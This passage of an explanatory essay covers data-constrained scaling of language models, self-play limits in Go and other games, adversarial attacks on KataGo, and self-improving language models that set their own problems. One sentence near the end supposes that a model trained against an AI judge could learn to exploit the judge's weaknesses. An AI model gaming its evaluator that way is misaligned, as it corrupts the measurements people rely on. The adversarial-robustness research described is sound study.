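where P is a constant that measures how readily the model overfits. Repeated tokens count as fully useful in the data term, but each extra pass also adds a penalty. The penalty doubles if the model is twice as large and halves if there is twice as much different text. A more flexible version fits better and shows that each extra pass does more harm than the last.

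This changes the advice to developers. Lovelace and colleagues trained one model according to each formula, using the same 500 million tokens and the same computing budget. The model based on Muennighoff's formula had 950 million parameters, trained for seven passes over the data, and reached a loss of 2.96. The model based on the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes, and reached a lower loss of 2.88.

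The best number of passes also differs between subjects. Developers often repeat a small collection of good text within a much larger dataset instead of repeating everything. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested this with collections between 1/40 and 1/10 the size of the training budget. The subject had the largest effect on the best number of repetitions, followed by model size. A single limit for all text, such as four passes, is therefore probably too simple.

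### Making a model memorise less

Overfitting comes partly from the training settings. Regularization means changing training to make a model less likely to memorise its examples. The usual method for language models is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter keeps a large value only if it repeatedly helps with prediction, so patterns that occur in many documents are retained better than details found in only one. AlphaGo Zero's loss included a penalty on large parameters for the same purpose.

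In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how far limited text could be stretched with unlimited computing power. They note that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold. To simulate a future shortage of text, they trained their models on only 200 million tokens.

With ordinary settings, both more passes and more parameters eventually made the models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then adjusted weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each size. The best weight decay for the larger models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it, every increase in size reduced the loss. Lovelace and colleagues offer an explanation based on the overfitting penalty in their formula, which fell by about 70% when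 weight decay was ten times the usual strength.

Kim and colleagues also used ensembling, training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The models trained on the same text but started from different random values and processed the text in a different order, so they learned somewhat different patterns. As with the vote among Go players, averaging cancels mistakes that the models don't share. Three models with 300 million parameters each performed better together than the fitted curve predicts for a single model of any size.

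| Method, using 200 million tokens | Lowest estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17, which is the source of the claim that a model can reach the same loss with 5.17 times less text. They got this number by extending fitted curves to infinitely many infinitely large models, which nobody can train. The best combination they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as ordinary training on 3.75 times as much data. Their best single model did as well as ordinary training on 2.09 times as much.

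An ensemble of eight models costs eight times as much to run as one, which would make it unattractive as a product. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight write text, then trained a single small model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The generated text mostly served to transfer what several models had learned into one, so this result doesn't settle the larger question of whether models can safely learn from text that models wrote.

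In June 2026, Xu, Wu and colleagues added another form of regularization in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Their models trained on each passage twice, once as written and once with randomly chosen tokens hidden. Hiding tokens makes a memorised passage harder to recognise, so the model has to rely more on patterns that also occur elsewhere. On top of strong weight decay, this reduced the loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

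Xu and colleagues also found that some earlier gains had come from comparing new methods with badly regularized models. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, had seemed much better at learning from repeated text. With ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and a standard model 3.88. With strong weight decay, both losses fell and the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.06.

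Another result from Xu and colleagues casts doubt on the Chinchilla calculation. The two columns in the earlier table differ by 0.048 in every row because the formula adds separate terms for model size and amount of text. In their experiments, however, having less text hurt larger models more. If this is also true at the scale of leading models, a shortage of text will hurt the largest models more than the formula predicts.

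### Turning more computing power into lower loss

With a good training method, more computing power should never make the best result worse, because a developer can leave some of it unused. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lovelace's formula breaks this rule. For 100 million tokens, the formula predicts that loss falls until training uses about 10¹⁸ operations and then rises.

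Baron and colleagues traced part of the problem to settings that stayed the same as models grew. They ran many small experiments to learn how weight decay and learning rate should change with model size, amount of text and number of passes. They also treated the number of models in an ensemble as something a developer could increase. On 100 million tokens, the older method reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. The new method reached 3.27 with the same number of operations and less than 3.20 with ten times as many. With better settings but no ensembling, the loss eventually began to rise again.

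The loss was still falling at the largest budget they tried, but under their formula it eventually levels off. The benefit of an ensemble of M models depends on 1 − 1/M raised to a power, which a simple statistical argument puts near 1. If the power is exactly 1, two models provide half of the possible benefit, five provide 80% and 20 provide 95%. Each additional model adds less, and the total benefit approaches a limit set by the text.

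Kim and colleagues estimate that training on 200 million tokens with infinite computing power would still leave a loss of 3.17. Their fitted curves suggest that infinite text would bring it down to about 1.9. Most of the difference comes from things a model could not learn from the 200 million tokens.

Leading models train on far more data, since 15 trillion tokens is 75,000 times as much as 200 million. Kim and colleagues tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, although their curves predict that the fivefold saving will persist with more. If it held at 15 trillion, either set of Chinchilla constants implies that it would reduce loss by about two-thirds as much as using all 300 trillion tokens would. That would make the shortage much less serious, but it requires extrapolating to nearly 10,000 times as much data as they tested.

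Baron and colleagues' rule for when to start ensembling also suggests that leading developers have little use for it yet. Under the rule, a second model becomes worthwhile when the computing budget exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens available. For 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations, about 2,900 times the largest training run in Epoch AI's list. A developer with that much text would do better to train one larger model or repeat the text first. For a specialised collection of 4 billion tokens, it is only about 2.5 × 10²², less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. These methods are therefore likely to be useful first in subjects where good text is already scarce.

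In one such case, Kim and colleagues took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The comparison exaggerates the value of ensembling because the ensemble also used better settings, while the 73-billion-token model used the original ones. Better settings accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement on the 4 billion tokens.

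### What loss says about capability

A reduction in loss of 0.048 can matter because loss is an average over every token, including commas and the second halves of names, and only a small share of tokens carry an important fact or step of reasoning. DeepSeek's two V4 models trained on almost the same amount of text, and if the Chinchilla law applied to models of their design, the larger one would have a loss only a few hundredths lower. Before any training beyond text prediction, the smaller model got 30.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, and the larger one got 55.2%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, they scored 86.9% and 87.5%. A small improvement in prediction can therefore accompany a large gain in one ability and almost none in another. A larger model can also still learn much more from a similar amount of text.

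Lower loss usually goes with better test results. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by an average of 9% on three simple tests, which they did not look at until they had chosen their methods. But in one of Lovelace and colleagues' comparisons, the model recommended by Muennighoff's formula predicted new text better than the one recommended by the Chinchilla law, yet did slightly worse on a set of 19 language tasks.

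Hiding tokens during training had similarly uneven effects. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered the loss by 0.03 and raised the score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 10 points, but two of their eight measures did not improve. The largest improvements in the model's predictions were often on ordinary words such as "and" or "of" after rare names or messy web text. Predicting these words better lowers the loss but doesn't obviously make a model more useful.

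A floor on loss limits what pre-training on human text can achieve, but not what a model can do after reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, for example, outplayed a network that was better at predicting professional moves.

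## Where self-play slows or fails in Go and other games

AlphaGo Zero could not run out of data as a language model can, because it produced new games for as long as it trained. A program that learns by self-play can still stop improving. Its play may be so close to perfect that little is left to learn, its network or computing budget may be too small, or its games against itself may never reach the positions it needs to learn from. A larger network or more computing power may help when the program is too small, but failing to reach the necessary positions is a limit of self-play itself.

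### How strength grows with computing power

Nobody knows what perfect play looks like in Go, so researchers have studied these limits in simpler games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The program MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then played them against each other and the best of them against MoHex.

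Each network improved for a while and then levelled off. But the best rating reached with a given amount of computing power kept rising, by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing power, until the top networks played as well as MoHex. The method as a whole levelled off in Hex only at perfect play. When a single network levelled off below that, the cause was usually the network itself or its training run.

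A rate of 500 points per tenfold increase is about 150 points per doubling, so a program with twice its opponent's computing power should win about 70% of its games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds, and notes that a player would win equally often in a very simple game where they draw two random numbers, their opponent draws one, and the highest number wins. A Hex program with more computing power may simply find more strategies to choose from, but Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

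Strength keeps rising, but each 500-point gain takes ten times as much training as the last. A graph of strength against training time would therefore seem to flatten long before the program reached any limit.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate quarters of the board. They measured strength by a number γ, defined so that a player's expected score against an opponent is its own γ divided by the sum of the two. An Elo rating is 400 · log₁₀ γ. In Connect Four,

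γ ∝ N^0.88 and γ ∝ C^0.55

where N is the number of parameters, given ample training, and C is the computing power used for training, given a network of the best size. Ten times as many parameters add about 350 Elo points, and ten times as much computing power adds about 220. The exponents for Pentago were almost identical. In Connect Four, the curve bent only when the networks were within about 10 Elo points of a perfect player.

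A bigger network can also make a program worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with different settings got higher ratings, so the programs had not reached perfect play.

In both games, players remove pieces from the board, so many different matches end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become very common in the training data. The largest Oware network got better at judging openings and then worse, while it kept improving at endings that a search could have solved anyway. Neumann and Gros think this forgetting probably caused the decline, although leaving out the late positions did not fix it. If they are right, a program can waste extra capacity when its own games contain the wrong mix of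 positions.

### How far Go programs are from perfect play

In Hex, each step up in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. At that rate, the ten steps from a 9-by-9 board to a 19-by-19 board would multiply it by about 280 million. This is only a rough guide to Go, which is a different game, but it shows how a method that masters a small board in three hours on one graphics processor could remain far from perfect on a full-sized board.

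Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, looked for indirect signs of how far Go programs are from perfect play. A perfect player would know the result of every position, so its estimated chance of winning would always be 0%, 50% (for a draw) or 100%. Real programs give figures in between. A perfect player would also gain nothing from search, whereas search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 points. Programs often switched to a better move even after millions of simulations.

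Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also had programs play themselves under scoring that allowed draws, with a person choosing between moves when the program rated several about equally. They assumed that perfect play would end in a draw. KataGo, a strong open-source program that learns by self-play, could reliably draw with itself, while weaker programs could not. Although a perfect player must pass this test, passing doesn't prove that a program plays perfectly, because two copies with the same blind spot may make mistakes that cancel out.

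On the 9-by-9 board, KataGo may be close to perfect in the main lines. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most openings that KataGo's earlier analysis had judged to be draws were still judged draws after a much larger analysis, but some evaluations of other moves changed a lot.

A match in July 2026 gave a rough measure of the gap between KataGo and human players. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, received two handicap stones and won 2–1 (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) values the two stones at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

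A gap of about two stones is surprisingly small for a program trained through years of self-play, though three games are a small sample. There may be little room for improvement above KataGo, or KataGo may have levelled off well short of perfect play. The time limit may also have weakened its play. We can't tell from the match which of these explanations is right.

### A problem from 1713

Many players consider Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, the hardest Go problem ever composed. Huge groups of stones race to capture each other with no margin for error, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. People have published books about the problem and still disagree about the solution. According to a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo began, programs before KataGo failed on it almost completely, and so did KataGo after 19 days of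 ordinary training.

Ordinary self-play games start from an empty board and rarely produce shapes like those in the problem. KataGo's developer, David Wu, therefore trained the existing network for another week on 28 graphics processors, starting about 70% of the games from positions in the problem. The rest were normal games to preserve the program's general skill. Of the games based on the problem, one-sixth began from its first position, and the others began further along, mostly in lines that people had analysed.

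Wu gave KataGo no information about which moves people thought were best. He adjusted the scoring so that KataGo rated each starting position as roughly even, which made the result depend on precise play.

By the end of the week, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that people had found, including one very strange move that it found only in the last few days. It also found apparent mistakes in the human analysis and new moves at three places in the main line. In the best human solution, Black wins by three points, but KataGo predicted that White would win by one or two. Its evaluations were still unreliable in some variations, where it needed tens of thousands of simulations to find the right move.

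Wu kept almost the same learning method, so the new starting positions probably made the difference. However, he ran no controlled comparison, and he did not know whether KataGo would have explored widely enough if every game had begun from the problem's first position. Most of the starting positions came from human analysis, though people gave KataGo no advice on strategy.

### An opponent that loses to amateurs

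A 300-year-old puzzle is unlikely to come up in a real game, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that an opponent starting from an empty board could steer KataGo into positions it misjudged. They trained another program, the adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than play like it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

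The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained another adversary. The new one gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

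Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, easily enough for superhuman play. With 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour even on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, because it is a poor Go player that exploits one weakness in KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

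Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both strong self-play programs, and people have used the attack against several more. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, recalled that the problem with rings was first noticed in about 2020 or 2021.

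Millions of self-play games had not removed this weakness, probably because both sides made the same mistake. If one copy of KataGo misjudges its ring as safe, the other copy does too and doesn't try to capture it. The mistake then doesn't lead to a loss, so nothing in training corrects it.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from ring positions. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, even though that version ran only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it again won nearly half its games against a version that searched much more.

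Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. The first defence was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The second was a new Go program that used a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The table shows how adversaries did after training against each program.

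| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations with a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The defences did make attacks harder. One newly trained adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096.

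Since the transformer program had the same weakness, KataGo's network design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing against a copy of itself does little to make a program explore. But lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. After nine rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo almost always beat the ones it had trained against but lost to new ones that made slightly different rings. It had plenty of examples by then but had not learned the general idea, whereas a person who understands one of these attacks can easily defend against the others.

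Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, has taken an interest in these attacks. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that he said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing silly, confusing moves, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. He believes he would have won in 2017 if he had known this. This can't be checked because DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

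### How improvement can go in circles

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of cycle, and a program learning that game could train against its latest version forever without getting better.

Suppose the program starts by always playing rock. By training against itself, it learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, so each would pass AlphaGo Zero's test of winning more than 55% of games against the current best, even though the program ends up back where it started. Elo ratings would not show this cycle because, as Jones explains, they are based on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a tournament between rock, paper and scissors, all three would get the same rating, even though each would always beat one opponent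 and lose to the other.

A program can escape the circle if it also plays against its older versions. Suppose those versions play rock in 50% of games, paper in 30% and scissors in 20%. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game, rock earns −0.1 and scissors −0.2. The program learns to play paper, but as more paper-playing versions join the pool, paper earns less and scissors earns more. Over time, the pool approaches one-third of each, a mixture that no opponent can exploit.

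Go is much less circular than this, since otherwise AlphaGo Zero could not have improved so steadily. Wang and colleagues cite an argument that games like Go become less circular as players get better, but their own results show that some circularity remains even at superhuman strength.

Self-play can go in circles more obviously in the video game StarCraft II. Players build armies without seeing everything their opponent is doing, and an army that beats one strategy may lose badly to another. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft program, in a league of opponents. The main players trained against themselves and against saved copies of earlier players, especially those they still struggled to beat. Other players, called exploiters, only had to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole. Copies of the exploiters joined the league too, so a main player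 that forgot an old defence would start losing again. AlphaStar also began by imitating human games, which gave it a range of strategies to build on. It reached Grandmaster, the highest rank for human players.

An exploiter does much the same job as the adversary that beat KataGo, but it does so during training, when the main player can still learn from its losses. Wang and colleagues suggest that a league might make Go programs harder to exploit, though it would take more computation. It could take much more, since finding new attacks in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. A league also may not remove every blind spot. Wu suspects that blind spots like KataGo's helped to keep AlphaStar, which trained in a league, from becoming clearly superhuman.

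*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses opponents and game environments together, because an opponent may be difficult only in certain environments.

### When people provide the variety

Long before AlphaStar, a project on the game of Tron used people as its varied opponents. In Tron, two players steer vehicles that leave walls behind them, and the first to crash loses. Funes's *Adapting to the Real Problem* describes a system that evolved new Tron programs by repeatedly varying the most successful ones and discarding the rest. The programs trained by playing each other and then played against people.

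Some of the new programs were very good against people and others were very bad. On average they were weaker than the system as a whole, even when the programs that had done best against people were used as trainers or parents for the next generation. Self-play kept producing new ways to play, but programs that beat other programs did not always do well against people. The system reached expert level because it kept the programs that people found hard to beat. Funes concludes that with self-play alone it would have stopped improving.

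The people only had to play differently enough to reveal which programs were good. They could do this without being better than the programs or showing them good moves. The Tron result is weaker evidence about modern self-play than the KataGo cases, because the Tron system had a much less powerful way of learning. AlphaGo Zero surpassed people without such help.

### Which opponents a champion still needs

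KataGo's history suggests that the Go player in the analogy, who stops improving because nobody stronger is left, could still learn from weaker players who play in unfamiliar ways. The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it exposed a mistake that millions of games of self-play had not corrected.

Self-play therefore still requires varied opponents, though not stronger ones. These opponents don't have to be human. Wang and colleagues' adversary started from a random network and used no human games, but it did need a different goal from KataGo's. Because it was trained only to beat KataGo, it found positions that two copies of KataGo would have been unlikely to reach.

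## Whether language models can improve on problems they set themselves

In Go, a copy of the program supplies both the opponent and the positions to practise on. A language model has no game to play, so researchers have it write problems as a "proposer" and answer them as a "solver". The same network can fill both roles if given different instructions. Models usually improve at first, but how long they keep improving depends largely on how their answers are checked.

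### Problems that a computer can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses short Python programs because a computer can find the right outputs by running them. The proposer writes a program and an input for it. The system runs the program twice and rejects it if it crashes, gives two different outputs or uses functions that could harm the computer.

Suppose a program deletes repeats of earlier letters in a word and reverses what is left, so that "banana" becomes "nab". The solver may see the program and "banana" and have to predict the output. It may see the program and "nab" and have to find an input that produces it, so either "ban" or "banana" would be correct. Or it may see a description and a few examples, such as "letter" becoming "rtel", and have to write the program, which the system then tests on examples the solver has not seen.

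The solver earns a reward for each right answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

If the solver gets 2 of 8 attempts right, its success rate r is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 1 − r, or 0.75. If it gets 7 right, the reward is 0.125. The reward is zero if all eight attempts fail, because the problem may be impossible, or if all eight succeed, because the solver has nothing left to learn from it. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder problems to keep getting rewards, so the difficulty rises as it does against an improving Go opponent.

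Zhao and colleagues started the process with one program, which returned its input. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had already learned from a lot of code. Its average on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems had practised on 57,000 of them and scored 48.6%. Qwen's mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on programs.

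The "zero" in the name refers to the practice problems, but the model had already learned from human text and code. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, gained only 3.2 points, from 16.0% to 19.2%. Qwen's coding models gained 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests that resembled the practice problems, the smallest of these seemed to level off, while the larger two were still improving after 200 training steps.

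Absolute Zero also relies heavily on Python as a verifier. This still counts as self-improvement under the definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), because the process runs without continuing human supervision. But this reliance makes Absolute Zero weak evidence about tasks that have no such verifier.

### When the model's own vote decides

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the verifier with a vote. It trains one copy of a model to write mathematics problems and another to solve them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. The system keeps a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one, which removes problems that are very easy or very confusing.

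Suppose the right answer is 14, but six of the ten attempts give 12. Training then rewards 12 and makes the solver less likely to answer 14. As with the vote among Go players, a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of the attempts share.

The model Qwen3-4B-Base scored 42.6% on a set of mathematics tests before training. Huang and colleagues followed it through four rounds of training and had Google's Gemini check 500 labels from each round.

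| Round | Score on mathematics tests | Labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth undid much of it. In a separate check of 200 problems per round, the share of labels that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated correct fell from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds. The two checks gave different error rates, but the share of wrong labels rose in both. One reason is that the problems got harder. The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's problems right but only 47% of the third round's.

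Using one network both to write the problems and to solve them gave worse results. Its score peaked at 47.3% after the first round and fell to 43.9% by the fourth, when only about a third of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. KataGo had a similar difficulty when it played Go against itself, because neither copy could exploit a mistake that both made.

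Wrong labels may not fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters started to get worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were right. But Chengsong Huang told VentureBeat that declining label quality is a fundamental problem for systems of this kind.

Other methods that rely on a model's own labels level off at about the same point. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems that it had labelled itself. Its average score rose from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds, then stayed level or fell.

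### Questions drawn from documents

A proposer that relies only on its own knowledge can seldom ask about anything new to the solver. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the proposer passages from 20,000 documents, most of them from the web. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, so the label comes from a document instead of a vote. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage.

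One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Later, it generated a problem about a fictional planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver had to find the distance to the star, which it could calculate using the ratio of the two diameters.

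On eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning, SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero and 40.7% for Absolute Zero. Liu and colleagues also tested SPICE without documents, which lowered its score from 43.9% to 40.7%. The documents therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the improvement in that experiment, and the rest came from practice on what the model already knew.

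Documents are a weaker verifier than Python, because a web page can be wrong and the proposer can misread it. Liu and colleagues also trained for only 640 steps, too few to show that documents prevent a plateau in the long run.

SPICE and R-Zero reward the proposer most when half of the solver's attempts succeed. If p is the share of attempts that match the label, R-Zero's reward is 1 − 2·|p − 0.5|, minus a penalty for near-duplicate problems. The SPICE reward is

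exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

where p(1 − p) is the variance, which is largest when successes and failures are equally common. The table leaves out the penalties.

| Attempts counted as right, out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero's rule gives the highest reward for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, although that success may be a lucky guess. When Liu and colleagues tried each rule within SPICE, the model scored 40.7% with Absolute Zero's rule, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 44.9% with their own. The choice of reward therefore mattered about as much as the documents did.

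Researchers have since extended the approach to other tasks. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role that writes code to draw images, so a model can train on questions about images without a collection of photographs. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching, and reports that they match or beat strong systems trained on human-written questions. *LongZero* (2026) applies the approach to reasoning over long texts.

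### Adding a few human examples

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) modified R-Zero to reduce its drift. Their version, R-Few, shows the proposer up to five human examples before it writes a problem. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated problems, selected from those it gets right between 30% and 70% of the time.

Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.9% on nine tests before training, 53.7% after training with R-Zero, and 56.7% with R-Few, which used about 11,600 human examples. A model trained on the full set of 232,000 examples scored slightly lower, at 56.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, however, scored 50.7% with R-Few and 54.3% when trained on the full set.

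R-Few also levelled off later than R-Zero. The human examples could have helped by supplying reliable answers or by making the generated problems more varied. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested variety separately by having models write 1,000 requests each and estimating how many distinct kinds there were. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12.0 kinds and GPT-5.5 produced 11.1. With a collection of existing requests as a guide, the figure rose to as much as 29.1, higher than the collection's 20.0. Even strong models therefore write rather similar problems unless something prompts them to vary the problems more.

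### How well models mark their own work

Qi, Baby and colleagues studied marking answers separately from writing problems in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026). They gave models a set of logic puzzles without the answers, then compared training on the models' own judgements with training on the true answers.

Everyone in the puzzles either always tells the truth or always lies. Suppose Anna says that Ben is a liar, and Ben says that they are both truthful. If Ben were truthful, Anna would be too, but then her statement about him would be false. So Ben is a liar and Anna is truthful. Puzzles with more people are harder because each additional person doubles the number of possible combinations of truth-tellers and liars.

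Google's Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0% of puzzles with two to eight people. Qi and colleagues had it judge its own solutions and trained it to prefer the ones it had judged correct. One round raised its score to 40.7%, and a second round on harder puzzles raised it to 44.8%. Two rounds using the true answers instead of the model's own judgments raised the score to 53.3%. More rounds using its own judgments did not bring it to that level.

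A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, came much closer. It revised its solutions in response to its own criticism and improved from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round with the true answers. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. A model apparently has to be fairly good at a task before its judgements are worth training on. This fits Patel's argument that self-play could work if models judge reasoning better than they produce it, though small models may not be able to do that.

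The gains were smaller on general reasoning problems, many of which had no answer that a computer could check. Practising on them raised Gemma 3 4B's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 75.8% to only 77.4%. Qi and colleagues think the model had trouble telling sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning.

Models can also judge writing by its appearance. Yu, Mou and colleagues assembled 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead a judge. Nine models had an average accuracy of between 36% and 54% in choosing the better answer, which rose to between 64% and 84% when they were given written criteria. Even with the criteria, a model training against such a judge would have many chances to learn its weaknesses.

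### New abilities or greater reliability

A better score can mean that a model solves problems it could not solve before, or that it more reliably solves problems it used to solve only sometimes. Researchers tell these apart by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt tenfold, to 50%, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 attempts rises only from 81% to nearly 100%.

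*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models favour solutions they could already produce and had narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

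In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that a model given many attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Answers on the AIME, a mathematics competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be correct, reinforcement learning did extend the range of problems models could solve.

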